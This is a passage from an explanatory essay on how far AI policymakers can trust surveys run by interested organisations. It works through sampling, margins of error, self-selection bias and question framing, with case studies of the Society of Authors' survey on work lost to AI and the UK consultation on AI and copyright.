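# How much weight AI policy should give to surveys by interested organisations

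## What these surveys are and how survey results go wrong

Governments and AI companies use surveys to learn what people think of artificial intelligence and how it has affected their work. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (Tahaei, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2024), a review of 44 papers that surveyed people about AI, reports that US policy and strategy papers on AI often cite survey results and that public surveys have also influenced OpenAI and Anthropic. Many of the surveys that reach officials come from interested organisations, which are bodies that stand to gain or lose from the policy the survey relates to. They include unions, trade associations, campaign groups and AI companies.

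An official drafting a rule on AI might receive a union's survey in which most members report losing work, a trade body's survey in which most firms report gains, and a national poll that matches neither. The results can conflict even if nobody lied, because the sponsors may have asked different people different questions, and the people who answered may differ from those who did not.

American polls on data centres, the buildings that house the computers on which AI runs, have produced very different figures. In July 2026 Axios (2026) reported a poll by Milltown Partners, a consultancy that advises leading AI labs, in which 38% of respondents would support a data centre near their home and 34% would oppose one. At about the same time, *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply*, from the Annenberg Public Policy Center, a university research centre, put opposition to new data centres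 in people's own area at 61% and support at 14%. Two campaign groups each found that the public would accept data centres on roughly the terms the group recommends. *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026), from the AI Policy Institute, reported that 72% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans would accept a local data centre built alongside guardrails on AI. Climate Power (2026), which campaigns for clean energy, found net opposition of 16 points to data centres that run on fossil fuels and net support of 25 points for those that run on clean energy.

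### The kinds of source

A survey describes a population, which is everyone the result is supposed to cover, such as all adults in Britain or all members of one union. Researchers pick a sample from a list called a sampling frame. In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known, non-zero chance of being invited. The yearly British Social Attitudes survey uses this method. *No revival in sight* (2026), by the research institute NatCen, explains that NatCen picks private households at random from a file of postal addresses and asks people there to answer online or by phone. The response rate, which is the share of invited people who answer, is always below 100%, so even the best probability sample involves some self-selection (people deciding for themselves whether to take part).

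An opt-in panel is a pool of volunteers who answer online surveys, usually for pay, so it has no sampling frame. The pollster weights their answers, counting some people more heavily than others so that the sample matches the population on traits such as age and education. Demand Progress, a US campaign group, used web panels for a November 2025 poll on a bill to block state AI laws. Its pollster weighted 2,257 likely voters by gender, race, education, age and presidential vote, according to the group's *National AI Toplines* (2025). Opt-in panels have spread because probability samples have become expensive, according to the American Association for Public Opinion Research's guide to good practice (AAPOR, 2022).

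A member survey is a questionnaire that an organisation sends to its members, who choose whether to answer. The Society of Authors, a UK union, used one to ask its members about work lost to AI. The membership list serves as the sampling frame, and the organisation knows how many people it invited, so it can publish a response rate. But the list covers only members, and people who join a union may differ from colleagues who don't.

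In an open consultation, a public body uses no list and invites views from anyone who wishes to respond. In a deliberative poll, organisers survey a recruited sample, give its members balanced briefings, have them discuss the issue, and survey them again. The second set of answers shows what people might think if they looked into a question, which can differ a good deal from what they think now. The Program for Public Consultation (2025) ran a similar survey on AI. It took 20 minutes online and gave respondents background and arguments for and against each policy, but did not include group discussion.

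Almost any of these surveys can be called "representative". Fourteen of the 44 papers that Tahaei and colleagues reviewed claimed a representative sample, and the papers used the word inconsistently. An official learns more by asking what the sampling frame was and whether the researchers chose the respondents or the respondents volunteered.

### What a margin of error measures

If 58% of a random sample approve of a governor's work and the margin of error is 3 percentage points, the figure for the whole population probably lies between 55% and 61%. By convention, pollsters use a 95% level, which means that about 95 samples in every 100 would give a result within the margin of the true value, as AAPOR's *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023) explains. For a simple random sample and an even split of opinion, the margin in percentage points is about 98 divided by the square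 root of the number of answers. A thousand answers give a margin of roughly 3 points, and two thousand give roughly 2. A subgroup of 200 people has a margin of nearly 7 points, so a press release's figures for one age group or one trade can be much less precise than its overall result.

The margin of error covers only the chance variation from drawing a sample at random. It does not cover errors caused by loaded questions, or by some people choosing to answer while others ignore the invitation. Without a random draw, there is nothing for it to measure, so AAPOR restricts the term to probability samples. *Opt-in Online Research* (Langer, 2026), a pollster's talk to the association's annual conference, quotes AAPOR's stronger wording, that a margin of error for an opt-in sample "is misleading".

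Sponsors of online polls still publish a margin of error. Demand Progress gave 2.4% for its web-panel poll, and the AI Policy Institute gave 4.2 points for 1,007 likely voters online. Climate Power's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, and Pollution* (2026) reports 1.3 points for 5,428 web interviews, the same figure the square-root rule gives for 5,428 random draws. That figure is calculated only from the number of respondents and doesn't account for who they were. AAPOR's code allows a measure of precision for opt-in samples if the pollster describes the statistical model behind it and how they checked its assumptions, but few readers of a one-page summary will see that description.

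### The arithmetic of self-selection

Jelke Bethlehem, a statistician at Statistics Netherlands, worked out how far self-selection can move a result. In the formula given by Bethlehem (2009), in *Can We Make Official Statistics with Self-Selection Web Surveys?*, every person in the population has some chance of responding, ρ (the Greek letter rho), and some answer, Y. The bias, meaning the expected gap between the survey's average and the true average, is approximately

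bias ≈ Cov(ρ, Y) / ρ̄

The top line is the covariance between the chance of responding and the answer. It is positive when people who would answer "yes" are more likely to respond, negative when they are less likely to, and zero when the two have no connection. It equals the average of ρ × Y over the whole population minus the product of the averages of ρ and Y. The bottom line, ρ̄, is the average chance of responding, which is the expected response rate.

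In an invented union of 10,000 illustrators, 2,000 (20%) have lost work to AI. Those 2,000 care about the survey, and 30% of them fill it in, compared with 5% of the other 8,000. The union receives 600 replies from the first group and 400 from the second, and it announces that 60% of respondents have lost work. The formula accounts for the whole error. Y is 1 for illustrators who have lost work and 0 for the rest. The average chance of responding, ρ, is 0.10 and the average of ρ × Y is 0.06, so the covariance is 0.06 − (0.10 × 0.20) = 0.04. The bias is therefore 0.04 / 0.10 = 0.40, or 40 percentage points, whereas the margin of error on 1,000 replies would be 3 points.

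More replies do not help if they come in the same proportions. A union ten times as large with the same habits would collect 10,000 replies, quote a margin of 1 point and still be 40 points out. A low response rate does not cause this error by itself. If every illustrator had the same 10% chance of responding, the covariance would be zero and the survey would come out near 20%. But a low rate magnifies the error from any connection between people's answers and their chance of responding. Suppose the union sends reminders that raise both groups' chances by 20 points, to 50% and 25%. The covariance stays at 0.04, the average chance of responding triples, and the reported figure falls to 33%.

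Bethlehem also derives the largest possible bias for a given response rate, ρ̄. It is the standard deviation of the answers (a measure of how much they vary) multiplied by √(1/ρ̄ − 1). For Statistics Netherlands, with response rates of around 70%, the maximum is 0.65 standard deviations. About 170,000 people filled in 21minuten.nl, a Dutch web survey open to anyone, in six weeks of 2006. They were 1.3% of Dutch adults, so the maximum was 8.61 standard deviations, about 13 times as large. The actual bias may be small in both cases. But on a yes-or-no question that divides people evenly, 8.61 standard deviations is more than 100 percentage points, so the response rate puts no limit on the bias.

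Weighting can remove the bias only if, within each group that the pollster weights, the people who answer hold the same views as those who do not. For example, young women with degrees who join panels must think like young women with degrees who never would. Usually nobody can check this, but in the 2006 Dutch election polls could be compared with the actual result. Three weighted polls from self-selected web panels were off by an average of 1.27 to 2.00 seats per party, and one of them gave the Socialist Party 32 seats when it won 25. A face-to-face survey with a probability sample was off by an average of 0.36 seats per party.

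That was one election, a long time ago, and opt-in polling has its defenders. Even Dutwin (2025), who heads a rival panel at the research organisation NORC, accepts in *It's Time to Be Honest* that opt-in estimates are often close to known benchmarks for a country as a whole, though he finds them less stable for subgroups. His concession deserves more trust than his criticism because it goes against his own interest. The criticism still matters for AI policy, where disputes often concern small groups such as translators, voice actors or junior programmers.

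Weighting also assumes that respondents are who they claim to be. In 2024 the Bible Society, a British Christian charity, commissioned the polling company YouGov to measure churchgoing. YouGov surveyed more than 13,000 people, according to The Daily Declaration (2026), and 12% reported going to church at least monthly, up from 8% in 2018, with the sharpest rise among the young. NatCen's British Social Attitudes survey, which had fewer than a third as many respondents in 2024, put weekly attendance at Christian services at 5% of adults in both 2024 and 2025, down from 8% in 2018. The society withdrew its report in March 2026. YouGov's *Conclusions of investigation into 2024 Bible Society study* traced part of the error to fraudulent respondents, who were most common in the hard-to-reach groups the survey had concentrated on and who moved the main result by a few points.

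YouGov took the blame and said the Bible Society had reported the data accurately, so the sponsor's interest did not produce the false figure. That interest may have helped the figure last, however, because a sponsor who likes a result has little reason to look for faults in it. David Voas, a social scientist at University College London, complained that experts had warned the society for most of a year and that it had declined to let other researchers study the data, according to Religion News Service's *UK's Bible Society on the defensive after retracting report on revival* (2026).

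AI has since made fraud easier. Langer cites one 2026 estimate that bots supplied between 6% and 19.6% of cases across several panels, and 41% in another. A different team put the figure at 4.4% on the panel company Prolific. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) reply that this second team overstates its case, and disclose that one of them works for Prolific and another has advised it. The true rate is unsettled, but even the low estimate is larger than the margins of error that sponsors print.

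### Question framing

Question framing is how the wording, the facts supplied, the choices offered and the order of questions affect answers. It can distort results even when the sample is flawless. YouGov split British respondents at random and asked each group one question about the European Convention on Human Rights. When the question was neutral, 20% were for leaving and 48% for staying. Of those who read that Britain should leave "so that it can better control who comes in and out", 38% agreed. A statement that gave a reason for staying left 21% on the side of leaving but raised support for staying to 61%. Net support for leaving differed by 37 points between the two slanted versions. Answer format had a smaller effect. On aid to Ukraine, asking whether people agreed that the government was not doing enough produced figures 5 to 7 points higher than offering "too little", "too much"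 and "about right". Question order can also change answers. In a 2008 experiment in the Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions*, 88% of Americans were dissatisfied with the country's direction when asked straight after a question about President Bush, compared with 78% otherwise.

The same devices turn up in polls on AI. The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) asked voters whether they agreed that technology companies have too much power over local communities in talks about data centres, and 80% did. No voters were shown the opposite statement. The poll then offered a choice between a moratorium on new data centres, which 23% chose, and "clear rules" with transparency, community input and protection against higher bills, which 57% chose. The second option is hard to object to. The Demand Progress poll first asked about the bill on state AI laws in its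 sixth question, after questions about distrust of technology companies and their influence over policy. At that point 57% of Democrats wanted states to keep the power to legislate. Two questions later, after reading that Donald Trump and some Republicans were the bill's main sponsors, 71% of Democrats wanted their leaders to oppose it. The two questions also differ in other ways, so the gap does not measure the effect of mentioning Trump. A later question set out both parties' arguments at length, so the questionnaire was not slanted throughout. Readers can judge the poll's questions only because Demand Progress published their full wording.

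Even when a question is neutral, people may have different things in mind when they answer it. In 2025, Second Raven asked 500 US adults whether AI products have more benefits than drawbacks, then had an AI interviewer ask what they had been picturing (*What Do People Really Think About AI?*). Of those who thought only of effects on individuals, 62% saw more benefits, compared with 31% of those who also considered effects on society. People sorted themselves into these groups, so a prior dislike of AI may explain some of the difference. Still, the result is a reason not to read much into a single figure for "AI".

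### Affective mobilisation

An organisation can also use a survey or consultation to stir up and display feeling, so that members act and officials take notice. This is affective mobilisation, and it need not involve deceit. Sociologists of protest have long held that anger at a perceived wrong draws people into a cause; James Jasper called the trigger a "moral shock". A questionnaire sent with an appeal to tell ministers what AI is doing to your livelihood draws on the same anger, and it changes who replies. Suppose the invented union's appeal raises the response rate among illustrators who have lost work from 30% to 50%, while the rate among the rest stays at 5%. The overall response rate rises from 10% to 14%, which looks like an improvement, but the reported share who have lost work also rises, from 60% to 71%. Bethlehem describes a real case from the Netherlands, where more than 90,000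 people voted online for the 2005 book of the year. Bible societies, a Christian broadcaster and a Christian newspaper campaigned within the contest's rules for a new Bible translation that was not among the nominees, and 72% of voters chose it.

Emotion is linked to how people answer surveys as well as to whether they respond. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) links fear that AI may become uncontrollable with concern that regulation is insufficient. Messages can also shift such opinions. In an experiment on 2,142 Americans, *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) found that positive messages about AI and the environment lowered support for regulation. Communications specialists test for these effects before a campaign begins. For example, the FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026)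 uses survey experiments to look for ways to shift public discussion. No study appears to have measured how much mobilising people through emotion changes the results of surveys on AI policy. The arithmetic implies that the effect could be large, but how often it is large is unknown.

### What a survey can be evidence for

Sponsors tend to combine several claims, and a survey that is good evidence for one may be useless for another. The invented illustrators can serve as an example for each claim.

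| Claim | Example | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Something happens at all | Some illustrators have lost work to AI | A few detailed reports that someone can check |
| How common it is (its prevalence) | One illustrator in five has lost work | A probability sample of illustrators, or a member survey with good information on who stayed silent |
| What caused it | AI took the work, and a weak market did not | A comparison over time, or with similar workers whom AI has not reached |
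| What a group wants | Illustrators want payment when companies train AI on their pictures | A sound sample of the group and a balanced question |
| How strongly it wants it | They would put payment ahead of other demands | Rankings, trade-offs, or action that costs something |
| What the public wants | Adults in general favour such payment | A probability sample of adults, or a deliberative poll for their considered view |

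If the union's 600 reports of lost work are honest, they establish the first claim. They show very little about how common such losses are. With 600 members reporting a loss, 400 reporting none and 9,000 not responding, the true share could be anything from 6% to 96% unless something is known about those who didn't respond. Cause is even harder to establish, because an illustrator whose client stops calling may not know why. Academic surveys share that limit. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024), a study of US opinion on AI, states that its data "can say little about causality".

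Polls can easily overstate how strongly people feel, because respondents give up nothing by stating an opinion. In the Demand Progress poll, 46% of likely voters said they would be less likely to vote for a member of Congress who backed the bill to block state AI laws. A few months later, when Climate Power made respondents choose between issues, AI ranked 30th of 40 in importance, although it was rising faster than any other. Both findings can be true, but a legislator who saw only the first would expect more trouble at the next election than the second suggests. The rival polls on one California AI bill make it similarly hard to tell what voters want and how much they care.

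Even a well-run union survey of illustrators provides no information about what the rest of the public wants. A national sample of 1,000 adults would include very few illustrators, if any, so it could not show how many of them have lost work.

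## The Society of Authors' survey of work lost to AI

In January 2024 the Society of Authors, which represents writers, illustrators and literary translators, surveyed its 12,500 members and other authors about generative AI. It received 787 responses. In April it announced that 36% of translators and 26% of illustrators had already lost work to the technology, and that 43% of translators and 37% of illustrators had seen the income from their work fall because of it. Theatre Full Stop's *SoA survey reveals a third of translators and quarter of illustrators losing...* reproduces the press release in full.

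The release does not give the number of people in each trade. According to *GenAI in Literary Translation*, from the language-industry news site Slator, 78 of the 787 respondents were translators, so the 36% amounts to about 28 people. Even if the Society had drawn those 78 at random, the margin of error would be about 11 percentage points. There is no count for illustrators. The release also omits the questions, so a reader can't tell whether respondents could say they were unsure if they had lost work. It gives lost-work figures only for translators and illustrators, although novelists, journalists, poets and scriptwriters also answered. The two trades in the headline may be the two that had fared worst.

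The Society was open about its purpose. In *SoA launches survey of AI, open to non-members*, a post on a writers' forum, Logan quotes the Society's hope for a "strong evidence base" to take to policymakers. The survey's introduction also described the Society's work in arguing for consent and payment, so anyone who read it knew its position before the first question. The Society later used the release announcing the results to urge members to vote at a meeting on 2 May that they did not consent to AI companies using their work.

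### How the figures travelled

Nicola Solomon, then the Society's chief executive, previewed the results at the London Book Fair in March 2024. Publishers Weekly's *London Book Fair 2024* (2024) reports that she brought up the charge that creators were panicking and replied that the survey had asked about the present: a quarter of illustrators and a third of translators "say they've already lost work". The press release a month later left out the word "say". It also left out "respondents", and so presented 36% of the translators who replied as 36% of translators.

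Some press coverage went further than the survey. The Next Web's *4 in 10 translators are losing work to AI* (2024) rounded up the share of translators who said they had lost work. 80 Level's *A Third of Translators, a Quarter of Illustrators Have Lost Their Jobs to AI* reported lost work as lost jobs, which are different for a freelancer with several clients. China Daily's *Survey finds generative AI proving major threat to the work of translators* (2024) had a Chinese headline saying that AI had left more than a third of translators unemployed. The Chinese text also misreported the 94% who wanted credit or compensation as 94% whose work had been used without either. The most careful headline was Literary Hub's *More than a third of translators think they've already lost work to AI*.

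The Society cited the 36% again in June 2025, when it launched a campaign for human translation. In January 2026, when the figures were two years old, a joint report by several creators' organisations repeated both, now describing them as "cancelled or redirected commissions", according to Publishers Weekly's *U.K. Creative Industries Call for an AI Regulatory Framework*.

Anna Ganley, Solomon's successor, told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee in November 2025 that over a third of the Society's illustrators had lost commissions to AI (transcript, *AI and copyright*, 2025). The Society had run another survey by then, so her figure may be newer. But the joint report still listed 26% of illustrators as losing commissions and 37% as losing earnings, so she could have been citing the earnings figure. The peers could not tell which from what she said.

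### The range the true share could take

The Society has more than 900 translator members. If it has exactly 900, and all 78 translators who replied were members (non-members could also take part), then 28 members had lost work, 50 had not, and 822 did not reply. The true share of members who had lost work could therefore be anywhere from 3% (28 of 900), if none of the 822 had, to 94% (850 of 900), if all of them had. For a trade that replied at the survey's overall rate of about 6%, the same calculation gives a range of 2% to 96%.

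Neither extreme is believable, and a narrower estimate needs an assumption about the people who did not reply. The simplest assumption is about how much more likely people were to reply if they had lost work.

| Chance of replying for people who had lost work, compared with the rest | True share of translators, if 36% of respondents had lost work | True share of illustrators, if 26% of respondents had |
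|---|---|---|
| Half as likely | 53% | 41% |
| Equally likely | 36% | 26% |
| Twice as likely | 22% | 15% |
| Three times as likely | 16% | 10% |
| Five times as likely | 10% | 7% |

If translators who had lost work were three times as likely to reply as those who had not, about 142 of the 900 had lost work. Of those 142, 20% replied, which gives the 28 respondents who reported losing work. Of the other 758, 7% replied, which gives the 50 who reported no loss. This calculation applies the self-selection formula from the previous section to the survey.

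A threefold difference is easy to imagine, because a translator who has just lost a client to AI has more reason to spend time on a questionnaire about AI than one with a full diary. The top row is also possible, because people who have lost most of their work may have left both the trade and the Society. The results alone do not show which row is closest to the truth.

The Society's survey may have mostly drawn people whom AI had already affected. In answer to another question, 22% of its respondents said they had used generative AI in their work. About six months later, the Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society (ALCS), which collects payments owed to writers when others copy their work, asked its members whether they had knowingly used AI as writers, and only 9% said they had. AI tools were spreading during those months, so the later figure should have been higher if the two surveys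 had reached similar people. However, ALCS has many academics and some retired writers among its members, which may explain the whole gap.

The Society could have reduced the uncertainty at little expense by telephoning 50 translators picked at random from those who had not replied. If all 50 had answered, it could have estimated the share of non-respondents who had lost work to AI to within about 14 percentage points.

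### Surveys of similar groups

The Australian Society of Authors asked nearly the same question and got a much lower figure. Of its 928 respondents, 6% had lost job opportunities because of generative AI, 47% had not, and 47% were unsure. This does not refute the British result, because the Australian figure covers authors and illustrators of all kinds, and the British society published no comparable figure for writers.

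The Australian survey also reports how many respondents were unsure whether they had lost work. That group is so large that the share of respondents who had really lost work could be anywhere from 6% to 53%, even before accounting for people who did not reply. If the questionnaire had offered only "yes" and "no", the unsure respondents would have had to choose one, and their guesses would have affected the headline figure.

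*Australian Authors' Sentiment on Generative AI* (Liang, Barrington and colleagues, 2025) gives a finer breakdown of answers. The Macquarie University researchers surveyed 419 members of the same Australian society at the end of 2024. Seven per cent were certain they had lost job opportunities to generative AI, 18% thought it possible, 23% were unsure, 31% thought it unlikely and 21% were certain they had not. A sponsor could truthfully report that 7% of respondents had lost work, or that a quarter had or might have. The researchers offered three prizes of $200, which gave people with no grievance a reason to answer. Their 7% is close to the Australian society's 6%, but this is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the society helped to recruit for both surveys and many of the same people may have answered.

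ALCS's survey had by far the most replies. Its report, *A Brave New World*, covers 13,574 responses from the summer of 2024, about 17 times as many as the Society of Authors received. But the survey doesn't help assess the Society's claim, because only 134 respondents were translators and ALCS didn't ask anyone about lost work.

In the ALCS survey, 71% of writers were worried about AI copying their style, compared with 86% in the Society of Authors' survey and 89% in the Australian society's. The ALCS figure may be lower because its respondents included academics and retired people. Academics were the least concerned of the four main groups when ALCS asked about AI companies training on their work.

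The ALCS report also shows how wording can affect survey results. According to its summary, 81% of respondents would want to be part of a collective licensing scheme if ALCS could secure compensation and individual deals were not viable. ALCS would run such a scheme. When respondents were asked more plainly whether they would be happy to support a licence permitting the use of works to train AI, 48% said yes, 17% said no and 35% were not sure. That result appears only in the tables at the back, because ALCS left out of the body of the report some questions it considered "only of specific interest to ALCS". Still, ALCS printed every closed question with its counts and offered other writers' organisations access to the data. The Society of Authors' release has nothing comparable, so nobody can check it for a similar gap between answers.

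University researchers can over-generalise too. Clementine Collett of Cambridge surveyed 258 published novelists between February and May 2025, and 39% reported that generative AI had already reduced their income, sometimes through the loss of side jobs such as copywriting. The University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work entirely* presents the results as the views of the country's novelists, without mentioning how many people Collett invited. The 39% is close to the Society's figures for lost income, but Collett surveyed a different trade a year later, when the tools were better.

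### Whether repeating a survey cancels the bias

If the same kinds of people reply each time, a survey that misstates the share of people who have lost work can still show whether that share is rising or falling, though it may get the size of the change wrong. Suppose people who have lost work are always three times as likely to reply as others, and their true share rises from 16% to 26%. The survey would report a rise from 36% to 51%, which is 15 points instead of 10.

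The mix of people who reply to a survey may change between waves. The Australian society's figure for lost opportunities rose from 4% to 6%, but the later survey was the first to admit non-members. *Four in five creators worried about AI-generated music competing with human-created music* (Moore, 2026) reports two waves of a survey by PRS for Music, which collects royalties for songwriters and composers. In the latest wave, with over 2,630 respondents, 79% worried about competition from AI-generated music, up five points from August 2023. The share who thought AI could harm creators' livelihoods rose seven points, to 76%. These are small changes for a period in which AI music improved so much. They suggest that opinion is fairly stable among the members who answer, but they can't show whether the other members agree, and neither question covered losses that had already happened.

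Campaigning can quickly change who replies to a survey. Isabelle Doran, who runs the Association of Photographers, told the Lords committee that 58% of the photographers in its February 2025 survey had lost work to generative AI, double the share five months before. Between the two surveys, the government opened a consultation on AI and copyright that angered many creators. If the true share had not changed, the response rate of photographers who had lost work, relative to that of other photographers, would have had to rise about 3.4-fold since the autumn. That is a large shift for five months, so some of the rise in reported losses is probably real, though it is unclear how much.

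The Society's next survey has a worse version of the same problem. The Society ran it to support its response to that consultation, and a blog post, *The Society of Authors Survey*, passed on the request for members and non-members to take part and help "generate maximum possible impact". Ganley later told the Lords that 86% of authors reported a reduced ability to earn because of AI. In January 2024 the highest comparable figure was the 43% of translators who said their income had fallen in value. Earnings may have worsened a great deal in a year, but the survey's wording and the reason for replying had also changed.

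### What a freelancer can know about a lost commission

Even with a perfect sample, a survey of translators would only record what they believe. Thomas Bunstead, who translates from Spanish, made this point when the Society's results came out, in remarks China Daily reprinted from the Guardian. He said that all freelancers have lean periods and can't always be sure of the cause, but that for now AI is "the obvious explanation."

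A column in The New Publishing Standard, a trade newsletter hostile to the Society, makes the same objection to a 2025 survey of UK comics creators, in which 36% (by coincidence) believed or knew that they had lost income to AI. The columnist argues that a client might instead have hired a cheaper human, done the job in-house, run short of money or dropped the project, so the figure is no evidence of what caused the losses.

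That goes too far, because some freelancers do know what replaced their work. Ganley described literary translators who once translated from scratch and whose clients now pay them less to correct a machine's draft. In the January 2024 survey, 8% of translators, or about six people, had used generative AI because a publisher or other client asked them to. The evidence is weaker when a client just stops calling, and the published results don't separate the two kinds of case.

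The survey's definition of generative AI was also a problem for translators. The Bookseller's *SoA launches new survey on impact of generative AI* reported when the survey opened that the Society's definition did not cover AI tools "such as those used for translation". Read literally, this meant that a translator whose client had switched to Google Translate had not lost work to generative AI. Respondents probably did not keep to this definition, since few can see which program a former client uses. The Next Web did not follow it when it illustrated the result with Google Translate and its rival DeepL.

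What survey respondents know depends on what they can check. In the ALCS survey of mid-2024, only 8% of respondents said that AI companies had trained models on their work, and 77% did not know. In Cambridge's survey of early 2025, 59% of novelists said they knew their work had been used. Novelists are a narrower group, but authors had also gained a way to check. In March 2025 The Atlantic published a database of pirated books that Meta had used for training, which authors could search by name. Liang and colleagues ran their survey before the database was published and noted that their respondents' answers might be different after it. Translators have no similar way to find out why a publisher has stopped contacting them.

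### Early warning and its limits

The best defence of the Society's survey is that nobody else was in a position to ask. The UK has about 55 million adults, so a random sample of 60,000 would contain about one of the Society's 900 translators. A freelancer who loses one of five clients is still employed, so the loss doesn't show up in unemployment figures. Tax records would eventually show a fall in income, but the Society had its answers within weeks, and the return covering January 2024 was not due until January 2025.

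Later events support the weaker claim, that translators were losing work to AI. In January 2026 the French arm of the romance publisher Harlequin replaced many of its translators with AI tools and freelancers who correct the output, according to Publishers Weekly's *PEN America Finds Literary Translators Underpaid, Underappreciated*.

Researchers who were not campaigning on the issue have also found such losses. For *Quebec Translators in the Age of AI*, Bowker and Rodrigues (2026) invited all of the roughly 2,750 members of Quebec's professional association to take a survey in late 2025. Many respondents reported losing work, though some were unsure, and 29% of those who answered a later question were thinking of leaving the profession because of AI. The completion rate was no better than the Society's. Of the members invited, 18% started the questionnaire, which took around 40 minutes,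 and 6% finished it. But Bowker and Rodrigues published both figures, and they defined AI to include ordinary machine translation. Feelings about AI in the profession were also more mixed than in the British survey, with 44% of those asked reporting mixed feelings, over a quarter positive and just over a fifth negative.

It is harder to establish whether translators and illustrators are worse off overall, because people who lose some work may gain more elsewhere. Doran's photographers reported an average turnover of about £105,000, up 21% in two years, although 58% had lost work to AI. A few large gains can raise an average while many people lose income, and turnover is not profit, but the two results together show that the share of people who have lost work is a poor guide to income. In a summer 2025 survey of 806 freelance and small-agency writers, nearly half of the freelancers reported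 less demand because of AI, while 21% of the advanced AI users reported more, according to Publishers Weekly's *New Report Examines Writers' Attitudes Toward AI* (2025). The Society's release contains no figure for work gained.

A fall in authors' income would not by itself show that they had lost work to AI either. Ganley told the Lords that authors' earnings had dropped by 60% over 16 years, a decline that began long before generative AI. In February 2022 CREATe, a research centre that studies copyright, surveyed ALCS members about their earnings in the 2019/20 and 2020/21 tax years, and its researchers had to consider Covid and Brexit as possible causes. That survey predates ChatGPT, so it could serve as a baseline. A repeat, broken down by trade, could show whether translators' earnings have since fallen further than those of poets or novelists. Members would still choose whether to reply,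 but they would be reporting earnings they could look up, and the comparison between trades would not depend on their guesses about why a client left.

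## The UK creators' campaign on AI and copyright

AI companies train their models on vast numbers of texts, pictures and recordings, and much of that material is under copyright. A company that copies it in Britain usually needs the owner's permission. On 17 December 2024 the government opened a consultation on whether to change the law, with four options:

- No change.
- Licensing in all cases. Companies would need a licence to train on copyright works, and a model from abroad would have to meet the same rule before its maker could supply it in Britain.
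- A broad exception. Companies could copy works for data mining, which includes AI training, without asking the owner.
- An exception with an opt-out. Companies could copy works unless the owner had reserved the rights, and they would have to disclose more about what they used.

The government preferred the opt-out plan. Its consultation was open to anyone and had received 11,520 responses when it closed on 25 February 2025. According to the UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 10,110 of them came through its online consultation site and 1,410 by email. Ministers published outline results in December 2025. Of the people who answered online, 88% chose licensing in all cases, 7% chose no change and 3% chose the opt-out plan.

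The Independent later reported that 95% had supported licensing, apparently by adding the 7% who chose no change to the 88% who chose the stronger option. This is defensible, because the present law already requires permission, but the two groups wanted different things. Those who chose no change had passed over the stronger option, which included a rule on foreign models.

The 88% is a poor guide to what the public wants, and it does not measure opinion among creators in general either. The 11,520 responses amount to only about one for every 4,800 British adults, and people who could accept the opt-out plan had little reason to write in. The government noted that most responses reflected the views of copyright owners and the creative industries, with a smaller number from the technology sector. It also warned that the AI users who replied might not reflect the full variety of sectors that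 use AI.

### Template responses

The government found that many responses from the creative side "either repeated or built upon" template letters or survey answers that interested organisations and individuals had written and distributed.

For example, CEPIC, an association of picture agencies, used *Email Your MP to Safeguard Creative Rights in AI* to circulate a draft consultation response by Ed Newton-Rex, a composer who campaigns against unlicensed AI training. It also circulated a link to a service, run by a coalition of creative organisations, that found a person's MP and supplied an email to send. CEPIC asked organisations to forward the link to their members, publicise it on social media and get influential members to share their own letters.

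Someone who sends a campaigner's template letter may agree with all of it, and few illustrators could answer technical questions about data-mining exceptions unaided. But the template cuts the time needed to reply to a few minutes only for people on one organisation's mailing list, and a thousand responses based on it may contain one argument. Sending the letter unchanged is in effect signing a petition, but a person who adds an account of a client who switched to AI supplies new evidence.

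The overview of the government's report doesn't give the number of responses copied from templates, but their possible effect can be estimated. If everyone who replied online answered the question about the options, roughly 8,900 people chose licensing in all cases, 700 chose no change and 300 chose the opt-out plan. If 5,000 of the 8,900 had copied a template and officials discarded those responses, support for licensing would fall to 76% of the remainder, and support for the opt-out plan would rise from 3% to 6%. If officials discarded 8,000 copied responses, licensing would fall to 43% and the opt-out plan would rise to 14%, still well behind no change at 34%. Templates alone therefore can't explain the plan's unpopularity among respondents. Removing duplicates also can't show what people who never replied would have chosen, which is the bigger unknown.

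The government said that officials read each response individually. That makes it less likely that they missed a good argument among many similar letters, though it can't correct for who chose to respond.

Some of the objections would have carried weight even if only one person had made them. The Freelance's *This is for the future of humanity* reports one from Isabelle Doran, head of the Association of Photographers. She told freelance journalists that a photographer who opts out on her own website has no control over copies that a newspaper has distributed or licensed elsewhere. The government's own analysis supports her. There is no single standard for marking works as off limits, some programs that collect web pages ignore the existing signals, and blocking others can remove a site from search results.

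Some respondents in AI and research also objected to the plan, though it should have pleased them. They thought the opt-out would leave Britain more restrictive than other countries and so fail to attract AI development. A minister could learn more from this objection than from many more letters from illustrators, because these respondents wanted a copyright exception.

### How "Brave New World?" reached 10,000 creators

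While the consultation was open, Parliament was debating the Data (Use and Access) Bill. Campaigners and their allies in the House of Lords, led by the film-maker Baroness Kidron, tried to use the bill to make AI companies disclose what they train on. According to Doran, the Lords tried five times and the government blocked each attempt. But the government agreed to publish a report on copyright and AI and an economic impact assessment, both due by 18 March 2026.

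Five creators' organisations then prepared their own evidence: the Society of Authors, the Association of Illustrators, the Independent Society of Musicians (ISM), the Association of Photographers and the actors' union Equity. Doran said that they feared officials would look only at the opportunities in AI, and that they hoped their report would "form part of the impact assessment". They launched *Brave New World? Justice for Creators in the Age of GenAI* on 29 January 2026, seven weeks before the government's deadline.

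The report drew on surveys of 10,000 people by bodies that represent over 80,000, according to Digital Camera World's *Generative AI could hollow out the photo industry within five years*. The Freelance's *Tell your MP now about the Brave New World of 'AI'* reports that each of the five organisations had its own member surveys to draw on, rather than one shared questionnaire, and that Rachael Drury, a researcher at the ISM with a recent doctorate on computational creativity, did much of the work of combining them.

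The surveys differed in date, trade and question. The figure for translators who had lost work came from the Society of Authors' survey of January 2024. The figure of 86% for authors who reported lower earnings came from the Society's later survey, at the time of the consultation. The photographers' average loss of about £14,000 came from their association's survey of February 2025. The ISM was still collecting answers from musicians in May 2025.

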